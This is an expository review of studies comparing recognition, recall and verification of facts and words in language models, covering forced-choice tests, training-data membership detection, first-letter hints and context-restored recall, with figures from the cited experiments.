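A score of 70% means the model knows 60% of the answers if there were four options, but only 40% if there were two. The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, whereas d′ allows for partial knowledge. A model that never knows the answer but can always rule out two of four options gets half the questions right, which under the formula equals knowing a third of the answers.

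### Recognising a sentence after one reading

In 1967 the psychologist Roger Shepard tested how well people recognise sentences they have studied. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, closely replicated Shepard's test on 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Orhan took 600 sentences from recent blog posts, trained each model on them one to three times, and then paired each studied sentence with a new one. Orhan counted the sentence with the lower loss, meaning the one to which the model assigned a higher probability, as the model's choice.

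After a single exposure, nearly all the models chose the studied sentence almost every time, and did better than Shepard's human subjects. The models remained very accurate when the new sentence was a paraphrase of the studied one, or the same sentence with "duty" in place of "obligation". To test recall, Orhan gave the models the first half of each sentence and had them complete it. They did poorly after one exposure, and most needed three to complete the sentences almost perfectly.

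Orhan then continued training one model on news articles. Its recall of the blog sentences dropped sharply within about ten updates, while recognition declined much less. For sequences of random words, recall fell to chance after about ten updates, but the model could still tell studied sequences from unstudied ones. In Tulving's terms, some memory of the studied sequences was still available, though the cue no longer made it accessible.

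Orhan compared the models' losses and did not ask the models whether they had seen a sentence before. The result therefore shows that training left a trace in the weights, but not that a model could use the trace to answer a question. The conditions were also unusually good for memory, because Orhan tested right after training and chose the training settings that gave the best scores.

A single exposure leaves a much fainter trace in ordinary training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with several thousand documents added. Methods that used only the trained model separated documents it had seen once from unseen documents with an AUC within 0.07 of chance. Since the AUC equals the score on a two-option forced choice, these methods would score at most about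 57% on a test like Orhan's.

### Facts that models confirm before they can state them

Nobody knows how often a given real fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues made up 150 facts. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, with no questions in the training data. The models were a small one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

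After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether Hoibalbali was the right answer. The second question was a yes/no recognition test rather than a forced choice, so they also asked whether Hoibalbali was the wrong answer, to offset any bias towards yes.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they learned to produce them. At some points in training, verification accuracy was well above chance while production accuracy was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss did not reveal the gap, since it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

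Forgetting went in the opposite order. When the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to verify the facts declined more slowly and then stabilised, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts. A model may therefore recognise an answer that it can no longer produce.

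In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact with a new one and trained the models only on the new version. The models switched to giving the new answer but still confirmed the old one. The training data included no statement that the old answer was now wrong. A forced choice between the two would not have shown that the models accepted both, because they would have had to pick one.

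The false statements in these experiments were rather easy to reject, however. According to the appendix, they paired the invented drug with a real disease, as in "Hoibalbali cures malaria". The models kept rejecting these, so they had not simply started to accept any statement about Hoibalbali. But a model could also pass by remembering only that both strange names had appeared in its training sentences, and not that they belonged together. Pairing Hoibalbali with a different invented disease would be a harder test. Davidson and colleagues avoided this because nobody can say that an imaginary drug does not cure an imaginary disease. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a recognition test with such recombined distractors, using facts about people and places that the models had just read in the prompt.

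### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues also looked for the gap in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models. They couldn't control what these models had trained on, so they chose facts from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. For each fact, they asked the model to produce the answer, to judge the true answer and to judge a slightly altered one.

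The results followed the same order as in the training experiments. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. For better-covered facts they could verify it, and for the best-covered facts they could do both. The models generally did better on newer facts than on older ones. Share prices reached the last stage earliest, while lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

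For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of the true scores and 12% of the altered ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. The two-option formula predicts that it would choose a true score over an altered one about 92% of the time.

The size of the gap, averaged over all three kinds of fact, depends on the correction for guessing. Davidson and colleagues report the gap as verification accuracy minus production accuracy, which is 28 points for GPT 5.4. But a model that guesses gets half of the yes/no questions right and almost none of the scores or prices. With two possible answers, the guessing formula simplifies to the share of true answers accepted minus the share of false ones accepted. The last column of the table shows the results of this formula for their figures.

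| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts the true answer | Accepts a false answer | Verification, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 34% |

The correction is crude, but it removes nearly all of the average gap. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models, and GPT 5.4 nano has the widest, at 39 points. But nano produced no right answers and did worse than chance at verifying them, so its gap is not a sign of latent knowledge. The gap for the 2013 basketball games is more convincing, since the verification score is still 68% after the correction, compared with 50% for production.

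Even there, the model may not have learned the exact score. If it has learned only that a game ended at roughly 100 to 90, it will usually fail to produce the score but can reject one that is eight points off. Refusals also account for some failures to produce an answer. GPT 5.4 mini and nano declined to answer most of the lottery questions, though no model declined to verify an answer. Gemini 3 Flash always gave an answer, so refusals can't explain its results.

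The models were also biased towards answering yes, and more reasoning sometimes increased this bias. When the researchers raised GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium, its acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for true answers and from 46% to 57% for false ones. Its performance at producing answers barely changed. Testing only true answers would have made the extra reasoning appear to improve recognition by 20 points. Researchers can guard against this mistake by including false statements, asking questions both ways or using forced choice.

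Davidson and colleagues looked for outdated answers using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. The models had more trouble rejecting a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later than rejecting a random song from the top ten. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with the earlier songs than the later ones, as one would expect if old answers survive an update. Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with both, which looks more like confusion between neighbouring dates.

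### Picking the right option without knowing the answer

Models can often pick the right answer from a set of options after failing to produce it themselves. Xia and colleagues found that models recognised about eleven of every twelve words they had failed to name. Such results are weaker evidence of knowledge if the models could have worked out the answers from the options.

To measure how well the right option can be identified from the options alone, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used test of 57 subjects on which random guessing would score 25%. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, it scored 83%. Wrong options written by language models seem to make the right one easier to spot. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, many of them added by GPT-4 Turbo, and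 the small model scored 41% on it, where random guessing would score 10%.

These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But large models can answer from the options without such training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three tests, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a test of school science.

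Balepur and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the answer options from an ARC question about exothermic reactions but hid the question. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

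A model can pick the right answer without seeing the question by guessing the question and then answering it, which takes real knowledge rather than a trick. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when models picked the right option, and 9% of the time when they picked a wrong one. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they chose, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

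The obvious control is to show models only the answer options and discard every item they still get right. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test questions, does this using a majority vote of three strong models. This control is strict because it also discards items whose answers the models know. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a less strict check, which pairs each question with the options from a different one. A model that relies on the question should then score at chance, and one that scores higher must be using the options. In that case, making the options more alike may solve the problem, as replacing the car engine with a gas stove did.

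A model can also use the options to calculate an answer it didn't know, for example by trying each one in a maths problem to see which fits. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B hard maths problems with and without options. In 85% of the cases where the two results differed, the model had picked the right option but could not solve the problem without them. Showing it one option at a time, and requiring it to accept the right one and reject all the others, lowered its score to about 50%, close to the 52% it got without options. Researchers looking for stored facts should therefore use questions whose answers cannot be calculated, such as who won a past match.

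A drop in accuracy when the answer options are removed is ambiguous. Chandak and colleagues found drops of more than 20% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and see them as evidence that multiple choice overstates what models can do. A psychologist might instead call the same drops a failure of recall. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports drops of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for GPT-4o mini on questions about the news. Guessing alone would produce a larger drop in the weaker model, because it would have to guess on more questions.

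### Does the order of the options still matter?

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to every MMLU question in position A, then in B, C and D. With five example questions in the prompt, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was 57 points more accurate at its best position than at its worst. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 2 points. When the researchers told the models to think step by step and gave no examples, the difference was about 5 points or less for all eight models.

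Li and colleagues conclude that position matters much less in large models, but GPT-5.2's accuracy on Chinese questions still varied by 21 points with position, even with step-by-step thinking. *GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether models favour a letter or a place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoid option D, but D was always in the same place in that test, so the result doesn't show whether they avoid the letter or the place. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models that write test questions also rarely make D the right answer. A model that avoids D would therefore have an advantage on a test written by another model, unless someone reshuffles the options.

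Rotating the options removes that advantage, but a strong preference for one letter can still hide knowledge. A model that always writes A will score 25% on a fully rotated four-option test, however much it knows. Its letter probabilities may reveal that knowledge if the probability of each letter rises when the right answer is next to it.

### Has the model read this passage before?

Researchers' closest equivalent to a psychologist's old/new test is a check of whether a model was trained on a particular text, which they usually run because of copyright disputes. For DE-COP, Duarte and colleagues took passages from 165 books and had Claude 2 write three paraphrases of each. They then asked models to pick the original from the four options, repeating the question for all 24 possible orders. They used books published after a model's training as the baseline, since the model could recognise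 those originals only by their style.

On older books that were probably in the training data, ChatGPT picked the original passage 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 did so 73% of the time. Correcting for guessing lowers ChatGPT's score only to 63%. When given the start of a passage and asked for the rest, ChatGPT succeeded less than 2% of the time and Claude at most 8%. So the models recognised many passages they could not continue, although some failures may have been refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

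An original can also stand out because a person wrote it and a machine wrote the paraphrases. Ten human volunteers scored only 34%, and they did better on the recent books than on the older ones, so the difference in style was not obvious to them. A model may be better at spotting this difference. Claude separated older from newer books with an AUC of 0.95 when Claude had written the paraphrases, but 0.88 when ChatGPT had. Some of the paraphrases were also poor. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the data included error messages, and paraphrases from 20% to 250% of the original's length. Comparing old books with new ones corrects for such flaws only if the flaws are equally common in both.

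*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used the method to test whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled text from O'Reilly Media's technical books. GPT-4o's scores separated books published before its training cutoff from later ones with an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o mini, which has the same cutoff, reached only 0.56. If the older books were easier merely because of their date, they should probably have been easier for GPT-4o mini too, but the smaller model may also just have memorised less. The result for GPT-4o rests on 24 books, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. The researchers later found that two of the books they had treated as unseen might not have been.

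To avoid the problem of dates, Banaei and colleagues matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include in the training data. They also compared their model with an official version of OLMo 2 that had trained on the same data without the inserted documents. This comparison showed that similar texts left out of training are a necessary control. The new model gave higher probability to scientific papers that neither model had trained on, because it had trained on other papers like them, and this effect was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper.

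Even with the official version for comparison, the AUC for documents read once was only 0.77. The simplest method caught 3.8% of the documents the model had read, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unread ones. DE-COP is also much weaker on single passages than on whole books. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) reports single-passage scores of only about 58 to 63 out of 100. But combining evidence from many documents makes detection easier. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. After the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

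## Does a hint bring out a word the model could not produce?

Xia and colleagues gave models the first letter of English words that the models had failed 21 times to name from their definitions. With this hint, the models produced 62% of the words within 20 more tries. They still had to produce each word themselves, which a recognition test does not require. But a first letter rules out most other words, so a model might succeed by narrowing the options rather than by retrieving a memory.

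### Words on the tip of the tongue

A word is on the tip of someone's tongue when they know it but cannot recall it. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, induced this state by reading people the definitions of rare English words and asking for the words. They collected several hundred cases. Before people recalled the missing word, they knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and which one was stressed. The closer they were to recalling it, the more accurate these details were.

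In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (1965), the psychologist J. T. Hart tested how accurate the feeling of knowing is. Hart asked people questions, had them judge whether they would recognise the answers they had failed to recall, and then gave them a recognition test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe one question about the planets, with the options Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the feeling predicted fairly accurately which answers people would recognise. Many later studies replicated this, according to Koriat (1995).

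However, *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) proposes that people base this feeling of knowing on whatever comes to mind, correct or not, while they search for the answer. The feeling may therefore not directly reflect what is in memory.

Hints also help people recall words. In *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, Meyer and Bock (1992) gave people definitions of rare words, each followed by a cue word. Cues that sounded like the missing word helped people retrieve it more than unrelated cues did.

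### Twenty-one failures and one letter

Xia and colleagues adapted these methods to language models. They took 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions from dictionaries, leaving out proper names and definitions that gave away part of the answer. A model then reworded the definitions so that the models being tested could not match them to a memorised dictionary entry. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama-3.1 in both languages.

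Each model had 21 tries at each word, one with greedy decoding and 20 with random sampling, and acceptable synonyms counted as correct. Depending on the model, all 21 tries failed for 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. The models then took a four-option recognition test. One distractor was spelled like the target where possible, one had an overlapping definition, and one was a random word of similar length and frequency. A word counted as recognised if the model picked it in at least three of four orderings, and as unrecognised if the model picked it in at most one.

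One definition described the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting other countries. Qwen2.5-72B answered *isolationism* all 21 times, but it picked the right word, *unilateralism*, in all four orderings of the recognition test. When told that the word begins with u, it answered *unilateralism* in all 20 samples. It never gave that answer in 20 new samples without the letter, or in 20 with a wrong letter.

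Most cases were less clear-cut. Among the failures that the recognition test could classify, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. People seem to do much worse. Xia and colleagues cite a study in which people recognised 33.7% of the general-knowledge answers they had failed to recall, when guessing would have given 25%. The comparison is rough because the materials differed, but it is one reason Xia and colleagues do not claim that models have a human-like tip-of-the-tongue state.

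Some of the models' success at recognition comes from working out which option fits the definition. To measure this, the researchers replaced the right answer with a decoy, the wrong word that best fit the definition. Models consistently chose the decoy for 28–41% of items. When the right answer was an option, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. The difference could reflect real knowledge of the words, but it may overstate that knowledge because the right answer also fits the definition better than the decoy does.

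### Why a second try is the right baseline

Comparing the models' score with the hint to their earlier score of zero would be misleading, because the researchers selected words that the models had failed to produce every time. If a model has a 10% chance of producing a word in each sample, there is a 12% chance that the word never appears in 20 samples, and it still has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in the next 20. Some words would therefore appear on a second try even if the hint did nothing.

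Xia and colleagues measured this with what they call a matched retry, in which they drew 20 new samples from the same prompt without a hint. They also ran the test with a wrong first letter as the hint, or a wrong first character in Chinese.

| After 21 failed tries | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
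| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The hint helped by about 50 points in English and 30 in Chinese, the difference between the first two rows. All six models benefited in both languages, by between 14 and 55 points. The models did worse with the wrong hint than with no hint, so an extra clue alone does not explain the benefit.

The hint could also have helped by telling a model which of several good answers the researchers wanted. Three annotators checked the English words that models had failed to name, and a majority confirmed that 330 of the 640 definitions had only one suitable answer. For those 330, the hint's benefit was again about 50 points.

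Models also often produced words they had failed to recognise in the recognition test. Given the correct first letter, they produced 63% of the recognised English words and 49% of the unrecognised ones. In Chinese the figures were 36% and 25%.

### Pseudowords, decoys and harder options

A model might build a suitable word from the hint and the definition without having learned it. The researchers tested this by pairing definitions with invented words, or pseudowords, and giving the first letter as a hint. Four models produced the pseudoword in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. This is only weak evidence that models don't build words this way, because the prompt asked for a real word and the models had no reason to choose that particular pseudoword. The test also doesn't rule out building a real word from familiar parts, as someone might build *unilateralism* from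 *unilateral* and *-ism*.

When given the first letter of a decoy, the models produced the decoy on 14–21% of English items and 11–29% of Chinese items. When given the first letter of the target on the same items, they produced the target on 53–73% of English items and 20–46% of Chinese items. Part of this difference arose because synonyms of the target counted as correct but synonyms of the decoy did not. When both were scored the same way, the models produced the target 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese.

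The recognition results depended more on how strict the test was. When all three distractors had definitions that closely overlapped the one in the question, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words fell from 11.2 to 5.7 in English and from 4.9 to 3.2 in Chinese. The researchers also required four of the models to define each word correctly when shown it. Words that passed both tests outnumbered those that failed the harder recognition test by 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese.

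The strictest count treated a word as unrecognised if it failed either test or its recognition result was ambiguous. The ratio of recognised to unrecognised words was still 1.7 in English but fell to 0.65 in Chinese. Even under the milder count, Llama-3.1-8B had slightly more unrecognised than recognised words in Chinese. But it gave acceptable definitions for only 78% of the Chinese words it could produce, so the definition test probably rejected words it knew.

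The Chinese results are weaker evidence of latent knowledge, but they don't show that models store Chinese words differently. The Chinese definitions came from a Taiwanese dictionary and the word frequencies from mainland China, so some words may have been rarer than the researchers thought, and a hint can't help a model retrieve a word it never learned.

### Do hints work for facts?

Xia and colleagues ran the same test on 300 questions about facts rather than word definitions, and the hint had almost no effect. With a correct hint, four models produced 2.0% of the answers that they had recognised but failed to name, compared with 1.3% with a wrong hint. The questions covered 120 capital cities, 90 chemical elements and 90 multiplications of two-digit numbers. Each model failed on 96 to 101 of the 300 questions, which suggests that most of the failures were multiplications. Knowing the first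 digit of a product does little to help someone calculate the rest, so the result is weak evidence about facts that a model has to remember.

A larger experiment found that hints do help with such facts. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked 16 open models trivia questions and questions that people had typed into Google. They started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They looked only at answers of at least two tokens, so the hint was never the whole answer.

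The hint corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, depending on the model. The share was 40–50% for all but the three weakest models, and the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters were in that range. The hint also made some right answers wrong, but in every model it corrected more than three times as many. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

The first token of these English answers averaged three to four characters, so it can reveal more than a first letter would. Longer tokens helped more, but even a single-character token helped. The hint also improved accuracy in all seven languages that Sok and colleagues tested, though less in Arabic and Russian than in English and Spanish.

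### Retrieval or constrained search?

Xia and colleagues say their controls cannot distinguish between two explanations. A model may already be close to retrieving the word, so that the hint is enough for it to succeed. Or it may search the words it knows for one that begins with the right letter and fits the definition.

The arithmetic of probabilities shows why the two are hard to tell apart. If a letter did nothing except rule out words that begin differently, the new probability of the target would be:

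p(target | definition, letter) = p(target | definition) / Σ p(w | definition)

The sum covers every word w that begins with that letter. Suppose a model gives *isolationism* a probability of 97%, *unilateralism* 0.2% and all other words beginning with u a combined 0.05%. Twenty samples would have about a 4% chance of including *unilateralism*. The hint u rules out words that begin with any other letter, which raises the probability of *unilateralism* to 0.2/0.25, or 80%. The hint removes the more probable *isolationism* without adding any knowledge of what *unilateralism* means.

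Sok and colleagues found that hints helped most when the model was already close to starting the right answer. A hint corrected 66% of errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but only 30% when that token had ranked below 1,000th.

If the hint worked only by shortening the list of candidates, letters that begin few words should help much more than letters that begin many. Xia and colleagues divided the English failures into three groups by how common the first letter was. The hint brought out 65% of the words with the rarest first letters and 56% of those with the most common. This small difference is some evidence against this explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

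A search would also find a decoy as easily as the target if both fit the definition equally well. On 44 English definitions where the fit was about equal, the models produced the target 62% of the time and the decoy 33%. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the rates were almost the same (32% and 31%). The English preference is some evidence for a stored link between the definition and the target, but it could also occur because the target is a more common word or appears more often alongside words in the definition.

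Sok and colleagues tested whether models were guessing from the hint. A model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with P might guess Paris without knowing the fact. They paired questions with the same type of answer and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer. For example, a question about an Olympic host city might be tried with the start of *Paris* and with the start of *London*. They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's likely first tokens, and compared cases where the model had given the two starts similar probabilities.

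Both starts changed the models' answers about equally often. But on 60–67% of questions, the four models tested were more confident in how they continued the right start than the other one. If they were only guessing a city from its first letters, that figure should have been about 50%. The models must therefore have had some information linking the question to its answer, but the effect was modest, so guessing may still explain many of the corrected answers.

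This doesn't settle the dispute between retrieval and search, because a model that searches through cities beginning with P and checks each against what it knows about the Olympics would also be more confident when it reaches Paris. For finding latent knowledge, though, it matters more whether the model has the information at all. Searching for *unilateralism* by meaning requires knowing roughly what the word means, or at least what its parts mean.

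#### Reading the model before giving the hint

A more direct test would be to look for the word in a model's hidden states before the hint. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) did part of this with three small models and descriptions of 200 objects. It compared the hidden state after a description with the state after the object's name, and ranked the right name against ten others by similarity. The score was 1 if the right name came first, ½ if it came second, and so on. At the best layer, the models averaged 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.27 for chance.

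The study then compared words that a model had failed to name with similar words that it had named. In both groups the model could pick out the right description. The similarity scores did not differ significantly, but there were only 15 to 34 pairs per model. Cárdenas Piepereit also copied the hidden states from the description into another prompt, which raised the probability of the name less for words the model had failed to name. The study concluded that information about the name was reduced in these cases but not absent.

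That information may concern the object more than its name. Removing two directions associated with the name from the hidden states barely changed the similarity scores, and a different method of reading the name from the states did little better than chance. A planned test with hints such as first letters was not run. Retrieval would be better supported if the hints brought out the words that had the strongest traces beforehand.

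### Can a model tell which words it could recover?

Hart's subjects could predict fairly well which answers they would recognise. Xia and colleagues told the models to reply "TOT" if they felt they knew a word but could not retrieve it, and "DK" if they did not know it. These reports were much less useful than the predictions of Hart's subjects, because they did not reliably show which of the missed words the models could recognise.

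A model asked for a word's first letter in a new conversation may answer for a different word. When the researchers gave the definition of *adventure* and asked for the first letter, a model that could produce *adventure* answered "E", apparently for *escapade*. They therefore followed Brown and McNeill and asked during the search for the word, after telling the model that its first answer was wrong. In the *unilateralism* case, Qwen2.5-72B then replied that it did not know the word, although it could recognise it and produce it when given one letter.

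Asking this way made some models report tip-of-the-tongue states much more often. Llama-3.1-70B had made only 10 such reports on 1,503 English definitions. It now reported the state for 78% of the words it had recognised but failed to name. But the reports were no more informative. The odds of a report were 1.06 times as high for unnamed words that had been recognised as for those that had not (95% interval 0.75 to 1.50), so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

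How often a model reported the state depended more on its model family than on what it could recognise. Across 14 models, the number of reports on the English definitions ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B, while the number of recognised failures varied only about fourfold.

Signals computed from the models did better at predicting whether a model would fail to name a word, but not at telling the two kinds of failure apart. The table gives the range of AUCs (0.5 is chance) for four models in two languages.

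| Signal | Failure or success at naming | Recognised or unrecognised failure |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | 0.46–0.66 |
| P(True) for the model's own answer | 0.72–0.84 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Probe of hidden states | 0.58–0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.56 |

The researchers also asked each model whether it would recognise the word among four options, and measured the probability it gave to "Yes" before it answered. This probability predicted whether the model would fail to name the word with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.70. It was the only signal that had some success at telling the two kinds of failure apart, doing better than chance in three of the eight cases. There were only 18 to 41 unrecognised English failures per model, so the test could easily have missed a weak signal.

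Predicting failure also doesn't require a model to monitor its own memory. Xia and colleagues predicted whether a model would fail on a word from how often the other five models failed on it, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. This worked better than the probe of the model's own hidden states, which may mostly have been detecting which words are hard for every model.

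## Does restoring the original context bring back a fact?

People remember something best when the cue matches how they learned it. Tulving and Donald Thomson called this principle encoding specificity in 1973 ("encoding" means forming a memory). Lancaster University's *Encoding specificity* gives the example of someone who memorises *tree* as part of *apple tree* and then has trouble recognising it in *family tree*. If the principle holds for language models, the best cue for a fact should be the text that surrounded it in training. Researchers can test this by taking a passage that was probably in the model's training data, cutting it off just before the fact, and seeing whether the model can supply the fact.

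### Words that people recall but do not recognise

Encoding specificity explains how people in Tulving's experiment could recall words they failed to recognise. Suppose someone studies the word *general* next to *military* and pictures an army officer. If she later sees it next to *specific*, the word means something else, and she may say she never studied it. But the cue *military* may still bring it to mind.

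Ozubko and colleagues measured how often people reject a word they have just recalled. Sixty-one students each studied 24 words and then produced words one at a time, saying after each whether it had been on the list. About half had no cues, while the others saw cues, half of which were closely related to a studied word. Students with cues rejected 22% of the studied words they produced, and students without cues rejected 7%. A stricter threshold for accepting words can't explain the difference, because the students with cues also accepted more of the unstudied words they produced (13% against 6%).

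The cues were so strong that, on average, 58% of people who had never seen the list would answer with the target word. In later experiments, brain recordings showed signs of recollection when people recognised a word they had recalled, but not when they rejected it. Ozubko and colleagues suggest that the cue may have brought up the rejected words through their meaning alone. Students who only recalled the words, without judging them, produced about as many, so ordinary cued-recall scores probably also include words that people would not recognise. The same doubt applies to a language model that completes a passage correctly, since the passage may suggest the answer.

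### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built their test, WikiProfile, from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions include the text, typically about 100 words, that precedes the fact in the article. In one, the text stops after "along with bassist" and the model continues it. The other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name.

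Four more questions come without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the item that comes later in the article (Bobby Paterson), and two reverse questions ask for the item that comes first (Love and Money). One question of each kind stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other rephrases it. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these, with four options each.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google. Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A question's grade is the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

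g = right / (right + wrong)

A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two questions asked with the passage. It counts as *known* if the model passes all four open questions asked without the passage.

The researchers tested the models with and without "thinking", which means writing out reasoning before the answer. They measured encoding only without thinking, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it had not stored. Combining the two definitions gives five profiles, shown here with the share of facts in each for four of the models.

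| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
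| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking. With thinking, Gemini recalled 58% of the facts it had missed, and GPT-5 recalled 64%. The range across all the models trained to think was 40–65%.

In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded far more facts, but they could not recall many of the additional ones. GPT-5 showed a similar gap between encoding and recall for rare facts. It had encoded 91% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, compared with 98% from the most visited fifth. But without thinking, it could recall only 53% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 78% of the encoded popular ones.

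People sometimes recall words that they fail to recognise, and GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. It passed both multiple-choice versions of the direct question for 86% of the facts it had encoded. For the other 14%, it could produce the answer from the passage but did not reliably pick it from four options. The share of such facts was under 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. A recognition test alone would therefore have missed some facts that GPT-5 could produce when given the original context.

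### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one question, but it counts as known only if the model passes four. This difference can create a gap by itself. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. Its chances of passing at least one of two questions, and all four of four, are:

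1 − 0.1² = 99%

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

These figures look a lot like GPT-5's, although the passage makes no difference in this example. Real results for the same fact are not independent, since a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another. The definitions should therefore still create a gap, but a smaller one than in this example.

It is fairer to compare the passage questions with the direct questions alone, because those have the same answer and the reverse questions ask for a different one. In the published figures, GPT-5 passed all four open questions, direct and reverse, for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, but it passed both direct questions for 83%. Leaving out the reverse questions therefore cuts failures from 35% to 17% of encoded facts for GPT-5, and from 26% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. About half of the apparent recall problem comes from facts that the models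 failed to recall only when asked in reverse.

Some of the remaining gap may come from requiring a pass on both wordings. Calderon and colleagues compared the wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Neither wording is harder on average, but a model could still pass one and fail the other on particular facts. The researchers also raised the pass mark from 50% to 99%, and their main conclusions held, but this check kept the rule of one pass against four. The cleanest comparison would be to ask a single direct question with and without the passage.

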